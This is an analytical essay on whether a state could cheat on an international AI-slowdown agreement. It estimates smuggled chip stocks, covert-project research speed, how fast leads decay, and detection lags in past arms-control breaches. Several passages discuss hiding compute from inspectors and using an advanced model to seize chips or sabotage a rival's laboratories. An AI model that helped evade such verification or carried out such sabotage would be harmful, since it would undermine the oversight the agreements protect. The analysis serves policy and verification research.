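Unlike the follower in Gan's model, a real covert project would be limited to the chips a state could hide. It would use them to train models, use the models to speed up its research, and eventually turn better models into military or economic power. The slowest of these steps would largely determine the accrual rate, the speed at which cheating adds to the lead.

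### How many chips could a state hide?

The best evidence comes from chip smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's. By comparison, OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

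Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. First, it added up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of that total. It then adjusted the total for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of all smuggling had come to light. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese resellers by the volume each one handles. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody has observed.

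These chips show that hundreds of thousands of them can cross a border against the wishes of the country that designed them. But Chinese companies bought many for ordinary business, sometimes a few hundred at a time, and a government would have to gather them up before using them in a covert project.

The most detailed analysis of a covert project is part of Plan A, a proposed deal described in full in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The deal would delay superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts, from about 2030 to 2040. Brendan Halstead led the work on covert projects (Hamamoto 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). The analysis supposes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and estimates how many it could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. *Additional research for Plan A* reports an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute,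 with a median of 1.5 million H100 equivalents. The estimate doesn't allow for later discovery.

Most of the remaining chips would be easy to account for, because they sit in large data centres and their makers know who bought them. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario, inspectors fail to trace about 1% of chip sales, and satellite images later reveal half of those chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who worked on the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5%.

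The branch of the scenario in which China cheats uses a lower figure, about 500,000 H100e in a world with 200 million. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already delivered slightly more than that by 2025, though those chips would be several years old by the time of the deal. If smuggling kept pace with world production and stayed at 3%, it would amount to 6 million H100e, more than twice the top of Plan A's range. Plan A assumes that chip tracking will be much better by then than it is now.

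### From chips to a trained model

A state with 500,000 H100e could quickly break a low limit. At the usual 40% efficiency, it would reach the ceiling of 10²⁶ operations in the example of states A and B in six days. Getting ahead of the best existing models would take far longer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. A training run that takes 100 days on 3 million H100e would take 20 months on the hidden chips, with none left for experiments.

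The project would also need buildings and electricity. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At the same rates, 500,000 H100e would draw about a gigawatt and cost $40 billion. Better chips would need far less power, which would make the project much easier to hide. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the power needs of a 27-million-H100e project at 7.4 gigawatts, or about 137 megawatts per 500,000 H100e. Smuggled chips are therefore valuable to a covert project for their efficiency as well as their computing power.

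A state could also spread the chips over many small sites. Training across distant sites used to require very fast connections, but Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. But Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run was about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. A government with half a million good chips could surely do better, but it might lose some time to technical problems.

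### Why one year of progress could take fourteen

To build a growing lead, a covert project has to keep finding better methods, not just train one large model. Researchers test new methods by running experiments, which need chips.

In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e were used for AI research before the deal, so a covert project with 500,000 H100e has about 0.5% of the pre-deal research compute. How much this slows the project depends on the returns to compute. If the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to the power β, a project with a share s of the pre-deal research compute moves at s^β times the old pace and needs 1/s^β years to make a year's worth of the old progress.

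With square-root returns, which Gan also assumes, β is ½. The project then moves at √0.005, or about 7%, of the old pace, so it needs about 14 years to make what used to be a year of progress. In the earlier model with invented payoffs, a very patient state could be deterred until its permanent lead reached ten months. At this pace, the project would need about 12 years to build that lead.

The table gives the number of years needed for one year of the old progress under other assumptions:

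| Returns to compute | 0.5% of former research compute | 1.5% | One-thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = ⅓ | 5.8 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| β = ½ | 14 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| β = 0.7 | 41 | 19 | 11 |
| β = 1 | 200 | 67 | 30 |

The 1.5% column is for a project with the full 1.5 million H100e that China might divert. The last column uses the estimate of a thirtieth from *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, which compares a covert project with the leading laboratories before the deal. Neither those laboratories nor the whole world is clearly the better baseline. Rival laboratories repeat much of each other's work, so the world total probably overstates how many chips the old pace required. But each laboratory also learned from the others, so its own chips don't explain all of its progress. The choice of baseline changes the answer from 14 years to five and a half.

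Returns to compute matter even more. Stronger returns make an open race after a long pause faster and more dangerous, but they make a small hidden project slower and less dangerous. In Forethought's reading of Plan A, ten times the compute makes research about five times as fast, which corresponds to a β of 0.7. The race would then be extremely fast, but the hidden project would need 41 years to make a year of progress.

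The scenario's dates are close to the square-root result. Its covert project would match top human experts in every field in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, about 14 years after the pause takes full effect. The model behind the scenario is more elaborate than this formula, so the match may be partly luck. Astral Codex Ten puts the time to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, at "north of a decade".

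### Leaks, faster research and worn-out chips

A covert project can also use other people's ideas. If published or stolen research adds progress at 5% of the old pace, the project's total pace rises from 7% to 12% of the old one, and the time it needs to make one year's worth of old-pace progress falls from 14 years to 8.3. If that research adds 10%, the time falls to 5.9 years.

Leaks don't add to the lead in the same way, because the state's rivals usually have the same ideas. The lead is the difference between the covert project and the legal frontier. Hamamoto reports an estimate by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, that going from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over would take about one year in a race and six under Plan A. Under Plan A, the legal frontier would then move at roughly 17% of the racing pace, more than twice as fast as the covert project's own research.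 The project would fall behind until the legal frontier stopped. In a complete pause, everything the project achieved would add to its lead.

The project's own AI could speed up its research considerably. If the pace of research doubles with each half-year's worth of progress, the 14 years shrink to 7.7. If it doubles with each quarter-year's worth, they shrink to 4.8, with the first quarter of the progress taking two and a half years and the last quarter less than four months. A rival that found the project halfway through those 4.8 years might see little reason for alarm, although most of the gains would come soon afterwards.

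Chips also wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A believed that most would break after about five years of use and asked how a covert project would replace them. With square-root returns, if chips fail at random after five years on average and the project can't get new ones, its pace falls by about 10% a year. Without help from better AI, all its future work would add up to about eight and a half months of progress at the old pace, so it would never complete a year's worth. If AI doubles the pace with every half-year's worth of progress, the project would still complete that year's worth, but in 14.5 years instead of the 7.7 it would take if no chips failed. An average life of five years may be too pessimistic for carefully run chips. But any project that takes a decade or more needs a secret supply of new ones, which gives its rival more chances to notice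 it.

### How much could automated research add?

AI progress has been speeding up. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon, mostly on software tasks, had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months in the most recent part of that period. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of around an hour.

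At 7% of the faster pace, time horizons would take nearly five years to double. A covert project may progress even more slowly, because the recent trend depended partly on developers having more chips every year, while a hidden stock stays the same or shrinks. Time horizons also measure what models can do, which is only loosely related to how much they speed up research.

Models that can do much of the research work may speed research up only modestly. If AI did half of all research work instantly, people would still have to do the other half, so research would go twice as fast.

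Automated research also takes chips that the project could have used for training. If a covert team had 1,000 researchers and each kept 50 H100e running AI agents, the team would need 50,000 H100e for the agents, a tenth of the hidden stock in the scenario. That number would grow as the agents took on more of the work.

A rival's legal programme can benefit from the same tools. IFP, a think tank that has proposed policies for automated AI research, notes that even a deliberately paced version of such research might improve AI much faster than today. If an agreement allows this, a covert project has to outpace legal programmes that are also advancing quickly.

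### What if the pause comes late?

One reader of the scenario asked why a covert project should need more than ten years to do one year of work. If the world would otherwise have reached superintelligence in 2031, a pause in 2030 would leave little work to do, and existing models would already have spread widely. The reader also doubted that China would accept being held a year behind the United States, so China might start the pause even closer to superintelligence.

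An author replied that compute drives progress and that a covert project would have very little of it. This partly answers the question, because work that a full-sized programme finishes quickly can take a project with half a million chips much longer. How much longer depends on the returns to compute. With β = ⅓, work that takes a laboratory-sized programme one year would take the covert project three.

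The time a covert project needs also depends on how much work remains when the pause begins. If only three months of work at the old pace remain, a project moving at 7% of that pace would finish in about three and a half years. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts this part of the objection, calling covert projects "much more worrying" if the deal starts once AI can already automate coding. It considers starting a year before that point, as in the scenario, safe enough, and starting earlier better still.

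### What if someone finds a better algorithm?

Estimates based on chip counts could also be wrong because researchers learn to do more with each chip. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a commenter assumed that simulating a human brain takes about one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 can perform about that many, so the hidden 1.5 million H100e could in principle simulate more than a million brains. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but this one suggests that the hidden hardware might be enough if anyone found methods as efficient as the brain's.

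The formula can roughly estimate the effect of such a discovery. If only the covert project had an algorithm that made each chip ten times as productive in research, its effective compute would rise from 0.5% to 5% of the former research total. With square-root returns, a year of progress would take four and a half years. A hundredfold improvement would cut that to 17 months.

Plan A lets compute grow and holds back new algorithms for exactly this reason, since algorithms spread to covert projects and chips don't. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan would do too little, because researchers could still share ideas freely and would probably find a far more efficient way for machines to learn. An author called the criticism overstated, since the plan includes serious attempts to slow such research. He or she was open to stricter limits on what researchers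 may publish if governments could manage the harm to public debate. Another commenter argued that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, so a small group is unlikely to make the breakthrough. If that is right, it is the best reason to think hidden projects would stay slow, but the commenter gave no evidence for the number.

A ban on publication would not remove the problem. If officials from both countries worked in each other's laboratories, as the critic suggested, both governments would learn of any breakthrough, and each could use it on its hidden chips.

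The authors also have doubts about a complete halt in which governments dismantle the chip industry. One of them imagined a project with 100,000 hidden chips making its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient by 2040. That would be equivalent to running 2030 methods on 1 to 10 million chips, and the project might be only a few years from automating AI research. The same author thought a project of that size would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has vastly more compute and better models.

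The scenario gives China's covert project a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing quickly enough to win, and concludes that China wouldn't find it worth trying. A reader who quoted this estimate on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, because China might sign the deal mainly to slow the United States down and run a covert project as a bonus. A low chance of winning is a weak deterrent if cheating takes few resources and getting caught would lose China no more than the benefits of the deal.

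*Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, criticises the argument about covert projects for relying heavily on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much compute they would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, has argued in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up. That seems likely if the project has to match an open programme with hundreds of times more chips, but it is less certain if the project only has to pass a rival that has stopped advancing. *Additional research for Plan A* itself says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

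### Turning a better model into power

A state with the best AI model still has to use it to gain an advantage, and people disagree about this step as much as about any other. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, described a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence" and those who, like him, do not.

Some military uses need much less than superintelligence. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that China's armed forces have asked suppliers for systems that help choose targets, detect American ships and submarines, and counter American satellites. According to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, the armed forces already buy models trained on American chips or on the outputs of American models. A lead of a few months might improve such systems. But finding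 submarines also takes sensors at sea, and a military has to test a new system and train people to use it. This work would give a rival extra time even after the covert project succeeded in the laboratory.

Software may avoid most of the delays in putting a more capable model to use. A model that is much better at breaking into computer networks could be useful within days, running on the same hidden chips that trained it. An economic advantage would probably take longest, since a country can't transform its industry in secret.

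A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a covert project would have to build factories in a world without much compute or robotics, and that other states would notice and bomb them. Under Plan A, the factories, robots and data centres would already exist. A secretly trained model could help its owner seize a few percent of the declared chips and then run on them. Hamamoto reports that world compute in the scenario reaches 60 billion H100e by 2034. Two percent of that is 1.2 billion H100e, about 2,400 times the covert project's initial compute.

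## Would a lead gained in secret last?

When state B discovers state A's covert project, A may already have chips, trained models and a good deal of new knowledge. B may be able to get rid of the chips, but it can never be sure that the models are gone, and it can't erase the knowledge.

### What discovery can undo

A could scrap the chips in front of inspectors or move them to a declared data centre. That would stop the project from getting any further ahead, but it wouldn't shrink the lead A already had.

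A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights. The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as these numbers are also known, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive. A can delete a model while inspectors watch, but it can't prove that nobody kept a copy. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, face a similar problem. Once they have published the weights, they permanently lose the option of withdrawing the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

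A hidden copy still needs chips to run on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so A would need 35 of them just to load a model the size of Kimi K3, and many thousands to use it as a large workforce of AI researchers or hackers. Seizing the project's chips would limit what A could do with the copy. But if inspectors found 99% of 500,000 chips, the remaining 5,000 could hold more than 140 copies.

The project's engineers would also remember which methods worked and which failed. Suppose they had made training 50% more efficient each year for two years. Even if inspectors destroyed every chip and every copy of the model, A could train an equally good one with 44% of the computation it would have needed at the start. B can't make the engineers forget, though it could narrow the gap by learning the same methods.

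### What wears a lead away

B could catch up by imitating A's methods, stealing its weights or making the same discoveries independently. It could also train its own model on the outputs of A's, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude.

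Secrecy blocks some of these routes. B can't distil a model that A never lets outsiders use, or imitate methods it has never heard of. It could still steal the weights if it had a spy in the project. B could also make the same discoveries without any contact with A, but the agreement may have kept its researchers from doing the relevant work. Better hardware would help B too, since it could buy new chips after the agreement broke down, while A's hidden stock aged.

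### How large are today's gaps?

The best evidence on how long AI leads last comes from comparing American models with Chinese ones, and closed models with open-weight ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school testing, with models in place of students. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + exp(difficulty − ability)), and it estimates each model's ability from the results of many models on many tasks. It can then compare that estimate with the abilities of earlier models.

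CAISI (2026) used this method and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the gap looked more like two months. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close together on a public set of graduate-level science questions (90% and 96%), but far apart on a programming test that CAISI had kept private (44% and 78%).

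A few weeks later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of an American model released six months earlier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a different measure, an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many test results.

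| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on hacking | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models overall | 4 on average, up from 3 in October 2025 |

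Many reports of a nearly closed gap between the top American and Chinese models give it as a percentage instead of in months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as almost completely closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives Stanford's figure as 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported about 3%. These figures can't all measure the same thing, since Stanford's gap in April was smaller than Bloomberg's in June. Percentage gaps also shrink when both sides approach a test's maximum score, even if one model is still much better at harder work.

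Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, divided opinion further. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and guessed six. Government tests of its hacking ability favour Mowshowitz's view. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to 28.5. On a set of 41 browser flaws, the best American models managed the most serious kind of attack in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 managed it in none.

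The gap could also widen again. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could lead to a gap of up to nine months.

These measurements suggest that a single model loses its lead within about four to eight months, while the leading country can stay ahead for years by continuing to advance. If discovery stops A's project and B resumes at full speed, B might match A's best model fairly soon. If both race openly, A's lead could last much longer.

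AISI's figures give a very rough decay rate for a lead between active competitors. The midpoint of its range fell from 8 months to 5.5 in about a year, and at that rate the gap would halve in just under two years. If leads decayed this fast, the agreement in the earlier example with invented payoffs could tolerate a lag of between two and four years. A secret lead might decay more slowly, because rivals can't buy access to the model or read about it.

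If progress speeds up, a gap between AI models can shrink in months but grow in capability. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, which corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months, so progress in early 2026 was probably faster.

### How quickly does covert compute lose value?

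A covert training run also loses value as chips and methods improve. If it takes too long, someone who starts later with better equipment will finish with a better model. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting.

Suppose A wants the best possible model by date D. A run of length L has to start at D − L, with the chips, methods and budget of that day. If these together improve at rate g, the run is worth an amount proportional to

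L·exp(g(D − L)).

A longer run has more time but starts with worse equipment. The value is highest when L = 1/g, where g is the sum of the growth rates for hardware, algorithms and spending. If these grow by 6%, 50% and 3% a year, then

g = ln(1.06) + ln(1.5) + ln(1.03) ≈ 0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030 = 0.493,

and the longest run worth starting is 1/0.493 years, or about 740 days. At current growth rates it is only four and a half months.

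| | Assumed under a strict treaty | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.06 times a year | 1.37 times a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year |
| Spending | 1.03 times a year | 3.5 times a year |
| Longest run worth starting | 740 days | 4.5 months |
| Time for a finished run to lose half its value | 17 months | 3 months |

The last row applies the same growth rates to a completed run, as *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) suggests. It compares that run with a new one that uses the latest chips and methods and a correspondingly larger budget.

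The treaty rates are guesses. Rahman chose them after corresponding with Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, who drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft aims to stop progress entirely by restricting computing power and research on algorithms. Rahman thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic. The current rates have better support, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives similar ones for hardware and algorithms.

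A treaty that slows progress makes the advantage from cheating last longer. At today's rates, the cost of reproducing a given model falls by about 76% a year, so B could soon match A's secret model cheaply. Under the treaty, it would fall by only 37% a year. If the treaty stopped all progress, the cost would not fall at all.

Parshall aims to find hidden runs within two years, because that is about as long as they are worth continuing. But a state doesn't need the full two years to gain a lead. Rahman finds that even six months of training on small hidden sites could far exceed the proposed compute limits. A model finished after six months would still have about half its value at the end of the two years.

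### What could preserve a lead?

A's lead might grow after discovery if its AI speeds up its own improvement. If A stays six months ahead of B and both double their capability at the same steady rate, A's model remains better than B's by the same proportion. The proportion grows if B stays six months behind but each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. A's capability would then become infinite at some date, though in reality it would hit a limit first. Three years before that date, A is 17% more capable than B. With a year to go, it is 50% more capable, and with five weeks to go, it is six times as capable.

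A can also try to keep its methods secret after B has found the project. This matters most if B depends on copying, as the follower in Gan's model partly does.

Most worryingly, A could use its lead to hold B back, for example by sabotaging B's data centres. A gap of a few months can make a very large difference on the hardest hacking tasks. In tests, the best American models succeeded at these about half the time, and Kimi K3 never did. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and tripping an alarm carried no penalty. B would presumably defend its laboratories much better.

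### Could the lead become decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether the leading project gets one depends largely on how long the transition to superintelligence takes compared with the gap between rivals. The leader will probably finish before anyone else begins if the transition takes days or weeks, but several projects are likely to go through it together if it takes decades. With gaps of four to eight months, the leader would finish before its rivals began only if the transition took less time than that.

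More recent work suggests that a lead could become decisive without an attack. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that if AI makes economies grow faster as they get larger, the country that starts ahead may keep growing faster than the others and end up with nearly all of the world's output.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that better models turn into power so quickly. They argue that people and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology, and they expect those changes to take decades. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread new technologies most widely through their economies, which were not always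 the countries that invented them.

A seems unable to gain power by either Ding's route or Davidson's until the project is public, by which time B can respond. A secret lead is more likely to be decisive if software alone is enough, for example if A's models could disable B's defences or AI programme. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is possible, which the hacking tests can't settle.

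### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had expected the Soviets to need as long as 20 years. The scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had guessed three or four years.

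Theft and imitation reduced the American lead in nuclear weapons. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the American plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. The Soviets also learned from the first explosions that a bomb would work, and an official American report published in August 1945 described the main ways of producing the material for one.

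While the monopoly lasted, it gave the United States less power than one might expect. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

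Bostrom thinks the United States may still have been able to gain a decisive advantage by building bombs as fast as possible, then threatening to destroy any Soviet nuclear programme. On this view, only a lack of will kept it from dominating. The 1949 assessment makes that doubtful for the early years, when the arsenal was even smaller, but less so for the period just after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five.

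The atomic bomb was slow to become usable military power largely because plutonium and trained assembly teams were scarce. Sceptics can point to that delay, but AI would face different limits. An advanced model might also help design a better model and quietly interfere with a rival's laboratory, which a bomb couldn't do. Once A had trained such a model, it could run as many copies as its chips allowed on the same day.

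## How long does hidden cheating go undetected?

If state B finds state A's covert project within a few months, A has little time to build a lead. The best evidence on how long detection takes comes from arms control. In four well-known cases, a state secretly broke a weapons agreement, and its rivals took about five to fourteen years to confirm it.

### Four broken agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union joined while expanding its germ weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and American experts disagreed for years about whether that was possible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, confirmed that the programme existed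 after he defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments protested privately in 1990, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme closed in 1992. Russia never opened its military biological sites to foreign inspectors, so it kept those sites, along with its scientists' knowledge.

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its declared nuclear sites about twice a year. Around 1982, after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. Western governments were suspicious by 1990, when British customs seized parts for nuclear detonators bound for Baghdad, but they knew little about the programme's size. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, the American target list included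 two nuclear sites, but inspectors with sweeping powers later found more than twenty. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July 1991, and the inspectors dismantled it, but one of the programme's leading scientists buried centrifuge parts and drawings in his garden, where they stayed until 2003.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. It also reaffirmed an earlier pledge not to enrich uranium. By the late 1990s it was buying enrichment technology from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. American officials suspected this by about 1999 and confronted North Korea in October 2002. A month later, the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its plutonium reactor and, in 2006, tested a bomb. It also kept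 its enrichment programme, and in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall of centrifuges.

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Daniel Coats, then head of US intelligence, said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* that Russia began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, and was testing it by the end of that decade. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* reports that American intelligence took six years to determine that Russia had violated the treaty. It may have taken that long because analysts disagreed about the missile's range, or because the early tests stayed below the banned range. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and announced the violation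 in 2014.

Russia had several battalions armed with the missile by the time the United States left the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reports that President Trump decided to withdraw in October 2018. The treaty ended in August 2019. Coats saw no sign that Russia would give up the missile.

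| Case | Breach began | First suspicion | Confirmation | Main response | Years from breach to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1979 | 1989 | Private protest in 1990 | 14 |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | About 1982 | By 1990 | 1991 | Dismantling from 1991 | 9 |
| North Korean enrichment | About 1997 | About 1999 | 2002 | End of oil shipments in 2002 | 5 |
| Russian 9M729 missile | About 2005 | About 2008 | 2014 | Withdrawal in 2018–19 | 9 |

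Several of these dates are approximate. The North Korean date is also disputed, because North Korea denied having an enrichment programme and American officials later became less sure how far the programme had got by 2002. Even so, suspicion came years before confirmation in at least two of the cases.

The responses had mixed results. Iraq lost its programme, but only because it had just lost a war and had to let inspectors into any site they chose. Ending the Agreed Framework freed North Korea to produce plutonium again, and ending the INF Treaty freed Russia to deploy its missile openly.

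### What the record leaves out

The table omits any state that cheated and was never found out. If each hidden programme has the same chance of discovery every year, the average lag is roughly the total number of years the programmes stayed hidden, divided by the number of discoveries. For these four cases that is 37/4, or about 9 years. A single undiscovered programme that has run for 30 years would raise the estimate to 67/4, or about 17 years.

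The table may also make inspections look worse than they are, because in all four cases the cheating took place where inspectors had no right to look. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Inspectors in Iraq and North Korea could visit only declared sites, and INF inspections had ended in 2001.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA failed to notice under its basic agreements with them. In the 1990s the agency introduced a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more kinds of places, often at 24 hours' notice. The protocol has had no known major failure, but almost no state is known to have tried to build a bomb while under it, so its record is weak evidence of how fast it would catch a determined cheater.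 Evaluations can be slow even with the protocol in place. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Inspecting often enough

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule at declared sites on the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, within about that time. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

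| Material | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the detection time goal is longer than the time needed to convert them into bomb parts, so a state could have the parts ready before the next inspection. Iraq planned something similar after invading Kuwait in August 1990. It intended to extract weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel that inspectors saw only twice a year, but the war interrupted the plan. Baker knows of no state that has actually tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under these safeguards in about 50 years of inspections.

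An AI agreement could set its inspection schedule the same way, with chips in place of uranium. If training runs were limited to 10²⁶ operations, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100e running at the usual 40% efficiency could reach the limit in 29 days. Inspectors would therefore need to check its activity at least once a month. A data centre with 10,000 H100e would take about nine and a half months to reach the limit.

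The uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but the computing needed for a given AI ability falls quickly. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, the smaller data centre could match today's nine-month run in about three months next year and in one month the year after. Inspections would have to become more frequent, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

### Breakout time in the Iran deal

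Negotiators used a similar calculation, called "breakout time," to set a target for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time was how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the time needed to build the bomb itself. American officials estimated that it was two to three months before the deal, and they wanted at least a year.

Breakout time is roughly the remaining enrichment work divided by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 standard units of work, and Iran's oldest type of centrifuge does a little under one unit a year. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of these centrifuges, which would need just over a year to do that work. The roughly 19,000 centrifuges Iran had installed before the deal would have needed between three and four months. Starting with partly enriched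 uranium is faster because much of the work is already done, so the deal also limited Iran's stock of it to 300 kilograms.

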